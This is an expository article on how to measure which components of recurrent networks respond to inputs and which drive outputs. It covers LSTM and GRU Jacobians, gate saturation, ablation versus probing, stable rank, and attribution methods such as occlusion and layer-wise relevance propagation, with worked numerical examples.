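# Measuring which parts of a recurrent neural network respond most to its inputs and drive its output

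## Recurrent networks and two senses in which a component matters

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, where an element may be a word, character, audio frame or sensor reading. At each time step, the network combines the new element with the hidden state from the previous step, a vector that carries information about earlier elements, and computes a new hidden state and an output. Passing the hidden state from one step to the next gives the network its memory. *Understanding LSTM* (Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris, 2019) describes ordinary feed-forward networks, by contrast, as limited to a static mapping from input to output.

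The same loop makes the network hard to analyze, because any number in the hidden state can affect any number in the next one. Researchers can rarely tell from the weights alone which parts matter, so they have to measure it. They can change the input and record which parts of the network change most, or they can change a part and record how much the output changes. A part may rank first by one measurement and close to last by the other.

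### From the simple update to stacked layers

The simplest recurrent network has one update rule and one readout:

```
h(t) = tanh( W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b )
y(t) = V h(t)
```

The input at step t is x(t), the hidden state is h(t) and the output is y(t). Each coordinate of h(t) is called a unit. Training sets the matrices W, U and V and the vector b, and the network reuses them at every step. The function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The first input of a fifty-step sequence can affect the last output only by passing through U and tanh forty-nine times, and in practice it has little effect by then. Staudemeyer and Rothstein Morris put the reach of simple recurrent networks at about ten steps.

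Long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, extends that reach to a thousand steps or more. It adds a second vector, the cell state c(t), and three gates. Each gate is a vector of computed multipliers between 0 and 1, one for each unit.

```
i(t) = σ( W_i x(t) + U_i h(t−1) + b_i )       input gate
f(t) = σ( W_f x(t) + U_f h(t−1) + b_f )       forget gate
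o(t) = σ( W_o x(t) + U_o h(t−1) + b_o )       output gate
g(t) = tanh( W_g x(t) + U_g h(t−1) + b_g )    candidate

c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)            cell state
h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh( c(t) )                    hidden state
```

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, so a gate value of 1 keeps the old value and 0 erases it. The input gate does the same for the candidate, which is the new content available at this step. The output gate sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state h(t). A cell can therefore hold a value for many steps while its output gate is closed, and the unit will appear inactive to anyone who records only h(t) during that time.

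The gated recurrent unit (GRU) drops the separate cell state. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes it as merging the input and forget gates into a single update gate z. The new hidden state is a weighted average of the old one and a candidate, and a reset gate r controls how much of the old state enters that candidate. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014) reports that when r is near 0, the unit behaves as if the sequence had just begun.

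```
z(t) = σ( W_z x(t) + U_z h(t−1) + b_z )           update gate
r(t) = σ( W_r x(t) + U_r h(t−1) + b_r )           reset gate
k(t) = tanh( W_k x(t) + U_k ( r(t) ⊙ h(t−1) ) )   candidate
h(t) = ( 1 − z(t) ) ⊙ h(t−1) + z(t) ⊙ k(t)        hidden state
```

Any of these networks can have several layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) arranges the hidden states in a grid, with time along one axis and depth along the other. Each layer has its own weights and hidden state, and it computes that state from its state at the previous step and the current state of the layer below. Only the top layer feeds the output directly.

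A "component" can be a time step, a layer, a unit or a gate. A time step is one column of the grid, meaning either the input or all the hidden states at that step, and a layer is one row. A unit is a single coordinate within a layer. A gate can be the multiplier for one unit or a whole gate, such as the forget gate of an entire layer. An LSTM language model discussed below has two layers of 650 units, which makes 1,300 units and 3,900 gate values at every word.

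*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that even methods billed as unsupervised assume some unit of analysis, and that an analysis that assumes the wrong one will fail. Single units are a reasonable place to start in a gated network, because each gate value multiplies a single coordinate, but the network may still store a quantity across many units.

### Response and influence

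A component's response is how much its activity changes when the input changes. Its influence is how much the network's output changes when the component is altered. The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of one vector with respect to another, measures both for very small changes.

A network of two units is enough to pull them apart:

```
h1(t) = 0.9 h1(t−1) + 0.1 x(t)
h2(t) = x(t)
y(t)  = 5 h1(t) + 0.1 h2(t)
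```

Both units are simplified GRU units whose candidate state is the input. The update gate is fixed at 0.1 for unit 1 and at 1 for unit 2. Unit 1 therefore holds a slow-moving average of past inputs, while unit 2 copies the current input and keeps nothing from earlier steps. We then raise x by 1 at a single step and leave every other input unchanged.

| | Response at once | Contribution to output at once | Response ten steps later | Contribution ten steps later |
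|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 0.035 | about 0.17 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 changes ten times as much as unit 1, but it contributes 0.1 to the immediate change in the output, while unit 1 contributes 0.5. Ten steps later, unit 2 has no trace of the event. Unit 1 retains 0.9^10, or about 35%, of its change and still shifts the output by about 0.17. Ranking the units by how strongly they react would put unit 2 first, even though unit 1 has the larger effect on the output at every delay.

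A unit's contribution to the output is its response times the output's sensitivity to that unit, which is 0.1 × 5 for unit 1 and 1 × 0.1 for unit 2. Response measures only the first factor, which depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose unit 2 stored 0.05 x(t) instead of x(t), with a readout weight of 2 instead of 0.1. The network would give the same output for every input, and unit 2 would still contribute 0.1, but it would now respond half as much as unit 1.

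Large trained networks can show the same split. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to trace a circle with two outputs, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a brief pulse at the start. One network began with small output weights and the other with large ones, and both learned the task. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each network's output from the top two principal components of its hidden state, the directions along which activity varies most. In the network with small output weights, the reconstruction had an R² of 0.99, meaning it captured 99% of the variation in the output. In the network with large output weights, R² was 0.005, and the reconstruction needed eight components to pass 0.9, although five were enough to cover 90% of the activity. The dominant activity of that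 network turned the same way for both pulses, while its outputs turned in opposite directions.

Schuessler and colleagues start their explanation from the identity that the size of the output equals the length of the output weight vector, times the length of the activity vector, times the correlation between the two. Stable recurrent dynamics keep the activity from becoming very small, so if the output weights are large, the correlation has to be low or the output would overshoot. The two-unit network fits this description, with output weights of (5, 0.1), an immediate response of (0.1, 1), and a correlation of only about 0.12 between them. However, Schuessler and colleagues measured how activity varied over whole trials, and the network generates most of that variation itself after the opening pulse, so large activity is closely related to a large response but is not the same quantity.

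### Information that a component merely contains

Decodability is a third property, often mistaken for influence. Information is decodable from a component if a probe, a small classifier trained on the component's activity, can predict it. In the two-unit network, the current input is perfectly decodable from unit 2 because unit 2 is the current input. If we change unit 2's readout weight from 0.1 to 0, the probe still scores 100%, but the unit no longer affects anything. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) make this argument formally with a small network of this kind, in which a probe finds information that by construction plays no causal role.

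Constructed cases prove only that the gap is possible. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, looked for it in a trained network of 27 million parameters that solves grid puzzles. The network recurs over repeated passes at the same puzzle rather than along a sequence. It has a high-level state that it updates once per cycle and a low-level state that it updates several times per cycle. Linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke the row, column or box rule. Rodrigues and Kang then removed from the state the exact direction that each probe used. This changed performance very little, and no more than removing random directions did.

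Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that unchanged performance after a removal does not establish that the network ignores the information, because a second copy or another pathway may preserve the behaviour. For example, if unit 1 had an exact duplicate and we scored the network only on whether its output is positive ten steps after a positive pulse, removing either unit would change no answers, but removing both would leave an output of zero. The puzzle experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the network does not especially depend on the directions the probes found. The network may still use the rule violations in some other form.

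The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a component affects the output although probes recover little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers, which are not recurrent, on an object-counting task. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions with the corresponding vectors from another image flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at these positions, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. A researcher who used probes to decide where to intervene would have skipped the middle layers.

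### What "dominant" needs before it has an answer

The most common way to measure influence is ablation, which means disabling a component by fixing its value, usually at zero or at its average, and measuring the loss of performance. (The choice between zero and the average can change the result.) Barez and colleagues write the effect of such an intervention as a difference:

```
s(S, x) = M( output for x ) − M( output for x with S replaced )
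```

S is the component or set of components, x is an input, and M turns the output into a single number, such as the probability of the right answer. Averaging s over a set of inputs gives the effect of S on a behaviour. A component is dominant if its effect is far larger than that of other components of the same kind and size. The researcher chooses M, the inputs and the components for comparison, and each choice can reverse a ranking.

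The output measure is the easiest to overlook. If the two-unit network had a second output equal to h2, only unit 2 would matter to that output. Rodrigues and Kang found a less obvious example in their maze-solving network. Ablating either state at every step hardly changed the share of path cells that the network labelled correctly, so neither state seems to matter much by that measure. But ablating the high-level state reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5 percentage points, and ablating the low-level state reduced it by 8.5, because one wrong cell can make a path invalid.

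A similar dispute arose over image classifiers. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviews experiments by Morcos and colleagues in which the units that responded most selectively to one class of image were no more important to accuracy than units with no clear preference. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) also examined accuracy on individual classes. It confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found it a reasonably good guide to the unit's effect on particular classes, where removing one unit could cause a large drop. Both findings can hold because a large drop on one class out of many barely changes overall accuracy.

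The inputs matter just as much. After a single pulse in the two-unit network, unit 2 responds ten times as strongly as unit 1, but unit 1 contributes five times as much to the output. If x instead stays at 1 for a long time, both units settle at 1. Their responses are then equal, and unit 1 contributes fifty times as much to the output as unit 2.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found the same dependence in the two-layer model with 1,300 units. They set one unit at a time to zero and tested whether the model still preferred the right verb form. For sentences such as "the boys near the car greet", removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. For sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets", removing unit 988 lowered it from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing either unit lowered accuracy by less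 than ten points on the other type of sentence. On a test set of naturally occurring sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. A study using only that test set would therefore have missed the importance of unit 988.

Which state appears dominant also depends on how the states are altered. In the maze experiments, ablation suggested that the high-level state was dominant. Rodrigues and Kang also replaced a state with the one the network had formed on a different maze. From the fifth pass onward, replacing the low-level state destroyed 43 to 56% of valid paths, whereas replacing the high-level state had almost no effect until the last pass. They conclude that the low-level state carries the route while the network is working it out, and that the high-level state matters most when the network delivers its answer. On that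 reading, which state is dominant in the maze network depends on the stage of the computation.

Finally, the loss of performance from removing a component means little unless it is compared with the loss from removing others of the same size. In a further Sudoku test, Rodrigues and Kang used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. They applied it to a version of the puzzle network trained by backpropagating gradients through the recurrent updates. Deleting the 50 most strongly active features lowered cell accuracy by 29.64 points, but deleting 50 random features lowered it by 29.63, so the first result is not evidence that the most active features were especially important.

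## How an input change travels through time and gates

A derivative describes how far the hidden state would move if one input changed very slightly, whereas ablation makes a large change to a component. The update equations give this derivative exactly, as a product with one factor for each time step between the input and the state. The factors show where a change fades, persists or grows.

### One factor per step

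In the simple network h(t) = tanh( W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b ), the input at step t can reach a later state h(T) only through h(t), then h(t+1), and so on. By the chain rule,

```
∂h(T)/∂x(t) = J(T) J(T−1) … J(t+1) D(t) W

J(k) = ∂h(k)/∂h(k−1) = D(k) U
```

D(k) is a diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the slope of tanh for unit i at step k, which equals 1 − hᵢ(k)². J(k) is the per-step Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of unit i's value at step k with respect to unit j's value at step k−1.

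In a network with a single tanh unit and a recurrent weight of 1.2, the slope of tanh is 0.75 when the hidden state is near 0.5, so each step multiplies a change by 0.9. About 35% of the change remains after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. If the hidden state stays near 0 instead, the slope is 1, and ten steps enlarge the change about sixfold. How strongly an input affects later steps therefore depends on the network's state as well as its weights.

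Backpropagation through time, the standard training method, multiplies the same Jacobians to work out how each earlier step contributed to the error. When these products shrink toward zero or grow without limit, the gradients vanish or explode, which makes simple recurrent networks hard to train.

*A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) proves that an input's effect fades if the recurrent matrix stretches every vector by at most a factor ρ below 1. After d steps, the effect is at most ρ^d times the norm of the input matrix. This condition is not necessary for fading, since the one-unit network has a weight above 1 but changes in it still shrink whenever its state is near 0.5.

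Networks without gates can also keep the factors near 1. Rusch and Mishra (2020), in *Coupled Oscillatory Recurrent Neural Network (CORNN)*, built an ungated network from coupled oscillators and proved that, under a condition on the size of its weights, no step can multiply a change by much more than 1. They tested it on the adding problem, in which the network reads a long list of random numbers and must output the sum of the two that are marked. With 128 units, it learned the task at 5,000 steps, while a plain tanh network failed even at 500.

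In a network with several layers, the derivative is a sum over the routes a change can take. In a two-layer network, a change in the bottom layer can pass to the top layer at any step, so there are 51 routes across fifty steps, and each contributes the product of the derivatives along it. Contributions with opposite signs can cancel, so the total derivative can be small even when the input change has large effects inside the network.

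### The separate paths through an LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, so its per-step Jacobian has four blocks: the effect of the old cell state and of the old hidden state on the new cell state and on the new hidden state. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026), a tutorial on forecasting chaotic systems, sets out these blocks, though its printed version has the new cell state where the old one belongs and omits the output gate's weights. Derived from the LSTM equations given earlier, the pieces are as follows, where diag(v) means a diagonal matrix with the vector v on its diagonal:

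```
Direct path, old cell to new cell:
    diag( f )

Indirect paths, old hidden state to new cell:
    diag( c(t−1) ⊙ f ⊙ (1−f) ) U_f       through the forget gate
    diag( g ⊙ i ⊙ (1−i) ) U_i            through the input gate
    diag( i ⊙ (1−g²) ) U_g               through the candidate

New cell to new hidden state:
    diag( o ⊙ (1 − tanh²(c(t))) )

Old hidden state to new hidden state, through the output gate:
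    diag( tanh(c(t)) ⊙ o ⊙ (1−o) ) U_o
```

While a change stays in the cell state, only the forget gate scales it, so the fraction left after many steps is the product of the forget-gate values at those steps. A gate held at 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of a change after 50 steps, and one held at 0.99 leaves about 60%. For this reason, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes gating as a learned adjustment of the recurrent Jacobian, which lets gradients through almost undiminished when the forget gate is near 1.

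Because the gate changes from step to step, a single low value can remove almost all of the effect of earlier inputs. If the gate is 0.99 for forty-nine steps and then 0.01 for one, 0.6% of the original change remains. An input just after such a reset can therefore matter far more than one just before it.

The output gate and the slope of tanh enter the direct path only once, when the network reads the cell at the end. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified formula that multiplies by both of them, along with the forget gate, at every step from one hidden state to the next. With a forget gate of 0.99, an output gate of 0.5 and a slope of 1, this formula leaves less than one part in a trillion of a change after 50 steps, whereas the direct path leaves about 30%. The formula therefore exaggerates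 how fast an LSTM must forget, although the paper's experiments did find saliency maps that fade for early inputs.

On the indirect paths, a change in one unit's hidden state can shift another unit's gates, which rescale whatever passes through them. Suppose unit B has a cell value of 3 and a forget gate of 0.5, and unit A feeds that gate with a weight of 2. If A's hidden state rises by 0.1, B's forget gate rises by about 0.05 and B's cell by about 0.15. B's cell changes more than A's hidden state did because the gate acts on the entire stored value. If B's forget gate were at 0.99, the same change in A would shift B's cell by only 0.006.

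A GRU has the same division into paths. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, give its per-step Jacobian, which becomes the following when z is the share of new content, as it was earlier, rather than the share kept:

```
J(t) = diag( 1−z )                                                direct
     + diag( z ⊙ (1−k²) ) U_k [ diag(r) + diag( h(t−1) ⊙ r ⊙ (1−r) ) U_r ]

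through the candidate
     + diag( ( k − h(t−1) ) ⊙ z ⊙ (1−z) ) U_z                     through the update gate
```

The last line contains the difference between the candidate k and the old state. If the two are equal, mixing them in different proportions gives the same result, so the update gate transmits no change, whatever its value.

State-space models such as Mamba lack these indirect paths within a layer. They update the hidden state as h(t) = Φ(t) h(t−1) + Γ(t) x(t), where the coefficients depend on the input but not on the hidden state. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) therefore writes the derivative of h(t) with respect to an earlier input as the product of the later Φ matrices and the Γ of that earlier step. (If Φ and Γ depend on the input at the same step, the last factor gains a term for that dependence.) The paper calls the resulting loss of long-range sensitivity unavoidable,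 because stability keeps every factor below 1. The loss is slow when the factors are close to 1. For example, a factor of 0.999 still leaves 37% of a change after 1,000 steps.

### Why a saturated gate has almost no derivative

A gate applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the input and the previous hidden state. Every path through the gate therefore contains the sigmoid's slope, a term such as f(1−f). The slope is greatest when the gate is half open and falls toward zero as the gate saturates (approaches 0 or 1).

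| Forget gate | Argument of the sigmoid | Slope f(1−f) | Change left after 50 steps on the direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 95% |

Forget gates preserve a memory best when they are close to 1, where the sigmoid's slope is small. If a cell holds 2 and its forget gate is 0.99, raising the sigmoid's input by 0.1 raises the gate by about 0.001 and the cell by about 0.002. A ranking of gates by how much they respond to small input changes would put this gate near the bottom. Yet forcing it to 0 would erase the stored value, and holding it at 0.9 instead of 0.99 for fifty steps would leave 0.5% of the value rather than 60%.

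Much of the confusion comes from taking derivatives with respect to different variables. The derivative of the new cell state with respect to the gate's own value is c(t−1), or 2 in this example, and saturation does not reduce it. Saturation makes the derivative of the gate with respect to the input and the previous hidden state vanish. A saturated gate therefore has a small response but may have a large influence, much like unit 1 in the two-unit network.

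The same holds for gates near 0. An input gate of 0.01 also has a slope of 0.0099, yet it protects the cell by blocking 99% of each candidate value. You can't tell from the derivative that opening the gate could overwrite the memory.

### How strongly each time step counts, and in how many directions

The derivatives with respect to all inputs, placed side by side, form the input-to-state Jacobian:

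```
J_in = [ ∂h(T)/∂x(1)   ∂h(T)/∂x(2)   …   ∂h(T)/∂x(T) ]
```

*Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dobson and Ragni, 2026) uses this matrix to calculate a contribution norm for each time step. This is the norm of the step's block, ‖∂h(T)/∂x(t)‖, and it measures how strongly the final hidden state responds to a small change in the input at that step. Plotting these norms shows which time steps dominate the response. Computing the whole matrix for a network of 200 units takes about 200 backward passes, one for each unit.

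A contribution norm measures how strongly the network's units respond to an input, but it does not account for the readout. In the two-unit network, the latest input has a contribution norm of about 1 and the input before it only 0.09, because unit 2 reacts strongly and immediately. But the output changes by 0.6 per unit of change in the latest input and by 0.45 per unit of change in the one before. Judged by the norms, the latest input is about eleven times as important, although its effect on the output is only a third larger. Multiplying each block by the readout matrix V before taking the norm corrects this by measuring the effect on the output.

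The norms also say nothing about direction. Two networks with two units each make this clear:

```
Network A:   h1(t) = h1(t−1) + x(t)     h2(t) = 0
Network B:   h1(t) = x(t)               h2(t) = h1(t−1)
```

After two steps, each input has a contribution norm of 1 in both networks. In network A, however, the two inputs push the state in the same direction. Raising the first input by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the state unchanged, so no later computation can detect the change. Network B stores the inputs separately, so any such change alters its state.

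The rank of the Jacobian counts the independent directions in which input changes can move the state, and it cannot exceed the number of units. Ordinary rank counts a direction even if the network barely responds along it. Stable rank corrects for that by using the singular values σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ …, the amounts by which the matrix stretches input changes along perpendicular directions:

```
stable rank = ( σ1² + σ2² + σ3² + … ) / σ1²
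```

A matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a rank of 3 but a stable rank of (100 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.02, so almost all of the response lies along one direction. Network A has a stable rank of 1, and network B has a stable rank of 2.

Dobson and Ragni compared three kinds of network, each with 200 units and run for 100 steps. The vanilla network has an ordinary recurrent matrix. The orthogonal network has a recurrent matrix that preserves the length of every vector, so repeated multiplication cannot by itself shrink or enlarge a change. The third network uses a shift structure, which extends network B. New input enters the top block of units, and at each step every block passes its contents to the block below.

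The first experiments used untrained networks, which received random inputs and then inputs that were correlated from one step to the next. In the vanilla network, a few recent steps accounted for nearly all of the response, and the stable rank soon stopped rising, far below 200. In the orthogonal network, the contribution norms were spread evenly over time, but the stable rank still levelled off well below 200, though later than in the vanilla network. Changes from different steps kept their size but came to overlap in direction. In the shift network, the norms were also even, and the stable rank rose steadily to the end of the sequence.

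Neither the vanilla network nor the orthogonal network solved the adding problem, even after training on it. The vanilla network's norms were steady for about the last ten inputs but rose sharply for earlier ones, a sign of unstable sensitivity over long spans. The orthogonal network's norms stayed under control, but its stable rank was still low.

In further tests with eight hidden units per sequence step, only the shift network solved the adding problem at lengths of 100 and 250. It was also the only one to solve a copying task, which involves reproducing ten symbols after a delay of 100 or 250 steps. The orthogonal network nearly solved the copying task at the shorter delay, but then its performance dropped.

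The Jacobians show that healthy norms can coexist with a collapse in direction. They are weaker evidence that low stable rank caused the failures, because the shift network differs from its rivals in much more than stable rank. For example, it has a built-in slot for every step, which suits tasks that require stored inputs. Some tasks also don't need a high stable rank. A network that solved the adding problem by keeping a single running total would have a stable rank of 1. Dobson and Ragni acknowledge that some tasks are effectively low-dimensional, but argue that overlapping sensitivities make it hard to assign credit to the right time step during training.

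They tested no gated networks and leave the effect of gates on rank to future work. For state-space models, *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* predicts that the rank of the Jacobian collapses with distance. However, the exact rank can stay the same while the response narrows. If two units multiply a change by 0.999 and 0.9 at each step, then after 100 steps the first retains 90% of it and the second 0.003%. The Jacobian still has rank 2, but its stable rank is almost 1.

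### What each gate controls in a random network

Another line of work studies large, untrained networks with random weights and calculates how the gates shape the per-step Jacobian. It mainly uses the Jacobian's eigenvalues, which are the factors by which one step multiplies a change along certain directions. A change along a direction with an eigenvalue near 1 persists for many steps, and physicists call such a direction a slow mode.

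Can and colleagues found a simple result for a GRU whose hidden state is zero. The eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane:

```
centre = 1 − z        radius = z × r × a
```

Here z and r are the values of the update and reset gates, the same for every unit, and a is the scale of the random recurrent weights. With z = 0.5, r = 0.5 and a = 1, the disc runs from 0.25 to 0.75 along the real axis. Lowering z to 0.1 makes it run from 0.85 to 0.95, so changes in every direction fade slowly. Raising r widens the disc. Small changes begin to grow when its right edge passes 1, which happens when r × a exceeds 1. The update gate affects how fast a change fades, but not whether it fades.

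Away from the zero state, the eigenvalues form more complicated shapes, but each gate plays a similar role. In an LSTM, according to Can and colleagues, the forget gate is the main cause of eigenvalues gathering near 1. All three gates affect the spectral radius, the size of the largest eigenvalue, though to different degrees. The GRU's reset gate also changes the number of fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged.

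Earlier theory had looked at singular values instead. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (2018) holds that keeping the average squared singular value at 1 is necessary for good training but not sufficient, because all of the singular values should be close to 1. A matrix with one squared singular value of 100 and 99 equal to zero also averages 1. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of LSTMs and GRUs* (2019) extended the approach to the standard gated networks. Both papers treat the weights as if they were redrawn at each step, and Can and colleagues warn that this assumption gives wrong eigenvalues for a network that reuses its weights.

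Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2021), in *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks*, extended the analysis to long-run behaviour in a continuous-time network with an update gate and an output gate. The output gate scales what each unit sends to the others, roughly as the reset gate does in a GRU. As the update gate became more switch-like, more directions became slow. When the researchers applied an input for ten time units along a slow direction, its trace lasted long after the input ended, while an input along other directions faded quickly. The network could therefore accumulate some inputs without special tuning of its weights.

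A more sensitive output gate instead made small changes grow faster and spread the activity over more dimensions. Briefly closing the gate could also erase a memory by resetting the state, which is otherwise hard to do in a network with many slow modes.

*Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) reports a related stabilizing effect in a network whose weights store patterns, so the effect does not require purely random weights. The theory describes what gates make easy before training. Training can then change the weights and gates in any way that lowers the error, so a researcher still has to measure what a particular trained network does.

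### Gates also set how much each delay counts in training

During training, the gradient sums contributions from every earlier step, each scaled by a product of Jacobians. A contribution scaled by 0.35 therefore moves the weights about a third as much as it would with a scale of 1, even if the nominal learning rate is constant. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) describes this as an effective learning rate that depends on the delay.

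Livi studied networks that resemble a GRU without a reset gate. The update gate was either a fixed constant, a single changing value shared by all units, or a separate value for each unit. He factored the product of Jacobians into the product of the gate values and a remaining matrix product, and treated the gate product as the basic rate of decay.

The rewriting is exact with a constant gate and a first-order approximation with a single changing gate. It is less accurate with a separate gate for each unit, because it reorders matrices whose product depends on their order. In all three cases the gate product measures decay poorly, because the gate in these networks multiplies the new content, not the old state. For example, unit 1 in the two-unit network has an update gate of 0.1. After ten steps, 35% of the change is still there, but the gate product is 0.1^10, or one ten-billionth. The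 remaining matrix product makes up the difference by growing by a factor of 9 per step.

Livi's simulations show how far the norm of the Jacobian product can diverge from the gate product. He measured how the norm fell with delay and fitted it as a power of the gate product. An exponent of 1 would mean that the gate product describes the decay exactly, while an exponent below 1 means that sensitivity lasts longer than the gate product predicts.

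| Update gate | Exponent on the adding problem | Exponent on a second task, sinmix |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | about 2.15 throughout | 2.11 falling to 0.42 |
| One shared gate | 0.43 falling to 0.30 | 0.36 falling to 0.18 |
| One gate per unit | 0.55 rising to 0.58 | 0.35 falling to 0.18 |

None of the exponents is close to 1. Most of the fitted curves followed the measurements closely, but with a constant gate, a close fit only weakly supports the theory, because any exponential decay is some power of any other. The results give firmer evidence that training changes how quickly sensitivity fades, and that on sinmix it made sensitivity last longer in all three networks.

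Livi also found that, across long delays, the top ten directions usually accounted for nearly all of the sum of the squared singular values of the Jacobian product, in both gated and ungated networks. This result concerns one delay at a time, so it does not settle the question that Dobson and Ragni left open. In a shift network, each input also occupies only a few directions, but different inputs occupy different ones, so the stable rank of the whole Jacobian is high.

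On a task that required adding delayed inputs, the largest singular value of the gradients across sequences was about 400 times the tenth largest in the gated networks, but only 6.4 times in the plain network. Livi trained the plain network with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and the gated ones with ordinary gradient descent, so the gates may account for only part of the difference.

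### Small changes around one input

All of these quantities describe very small changes around one particular input sequence, but real changes are often large. If a forget gate is at 0.99 and the argument of its sigmoid falls by 5, the slope of 0.0099 implies a new gate value of about 0.94, but the actual value is 0.40. Replacing one word with another in a language model can shift many gates this far at once, which the derivative would not show.

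Gate values also depend on the input sequence, so the Jacobian does too. A time step that dominates in one sequence may contribute nothing in another where a forget gate closes soon after it. Researchers can average contribution norms over many sequences, but the average may not describe any single sequence well.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that, for some of the settings they mapped, a stable resting state exists alongside chaotic activity. Every small change around the resting state dies away, so the Jacobian there describes a network in which the effects of inputs fade. Near these settings, a large enough constant input can push a quiet network into strong chaos.

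## Attribution scores tested where the right answer is known

Researchers use attribution methods to explain a whole prediction rather than the effect of a very small change. These methods score how much each input or unit contributed to the prediction, such as how much each word in a review contributed to its positive score. The methods often disagree, and with real text or sensor readings nobody knows which scores are right. Researchers have therefore trained recurrent networks on artificial tasks where they know beforehand which inputs determine the answer.

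### Five methods and one gated cell

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared five kinds of attribution method for LSTMs. Three of them take one line each, where f(x) is the output to be explained:

```
gradient            R_i = ( ∂f/∂x_i )²
gradient × input    R_i = ( ∂f/∂x_i ) · x_i
occlusion           R_i = f(x) − f( x with x_i set to 0 )
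```

A word enters the network as a vector of numbers. The two gradient methods add up the scores of the vector's coordinates, while occlusion sets the whole vector to zero.

These methods disagree even on a single memory cell that runs for three steps. At step 1, the cell stores a value a. At step 2, an input g sets the forget gate. At step 3, the cell keeps everything it holds and adds b.

```
y = σ(g) · a + b        with a = 2, g = 4, b = 0.5
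```

The forget gate is σ(4) = 0.982, so the output is 2.46.

| Input | Gradient | Gradient × input | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, stored at step 1 | 0.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| g, sent to the gate at step 2 | 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| b, added at step 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each method gives a different ranking. The gradient ranks b first because the output rises one for one with b, however small b is. Gradient times input ranks a first and g last. Occlusion also ranks a first but ranks g second, because setting g to 0 leaves the gate half open and loses almost half of the stored value. The gradient methods do not capture this loss because the gate is saturated.

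Occlusion also has a weakness, because zero does not mean "no input" to a gate. Replacing g with −4 instead would nearly close the gate and give g a score of 1.93, while replacing it with 3 would give a score of only 0.06. The occlusion scores also add up to 3.43, more than the output itself, because a and g act through a product and both get credit for much of it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids this double counting. It starts with the output value and passes it backward through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it. For a weighted sum z_j = Σ z_i w_ij + b_j, the rule is:

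```
R_i = Σ_j  [ z_i w_ij / ( z_j + ε · sign(z_j) ) ] · R_j
```

A unit that supplied 80% of a sum therefore receives about 80% of the sum's relevance. The small constant ε prevents division by a number close to zero. Both ε and the biases absorb a little of the relevance, so the total is only approximately conserved. A tanh or sigmoid passes its relevance back unchanged.

This rule does not cover a gate multiplied by a signal. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed giving all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argued that the gate has already had its effect by determining the size of the product, and hence how much relevance the product receives. In the three-step cell, this gives 1.96 to a, 0 to g and 0.5 to b, which add up to the output. Other researchers have split the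 relevance equally, giving 0.98 each to a and g, or in proportion to the two values, giving 1.32 to a and 0.65 to g.

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) supports the signal-only rule with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product of gate and signal is zero. The gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the signal must be zero at that point, and changing the gate there has no effect on the product. The result is exact when the signal is linear and approximate when it passes through a tanh.

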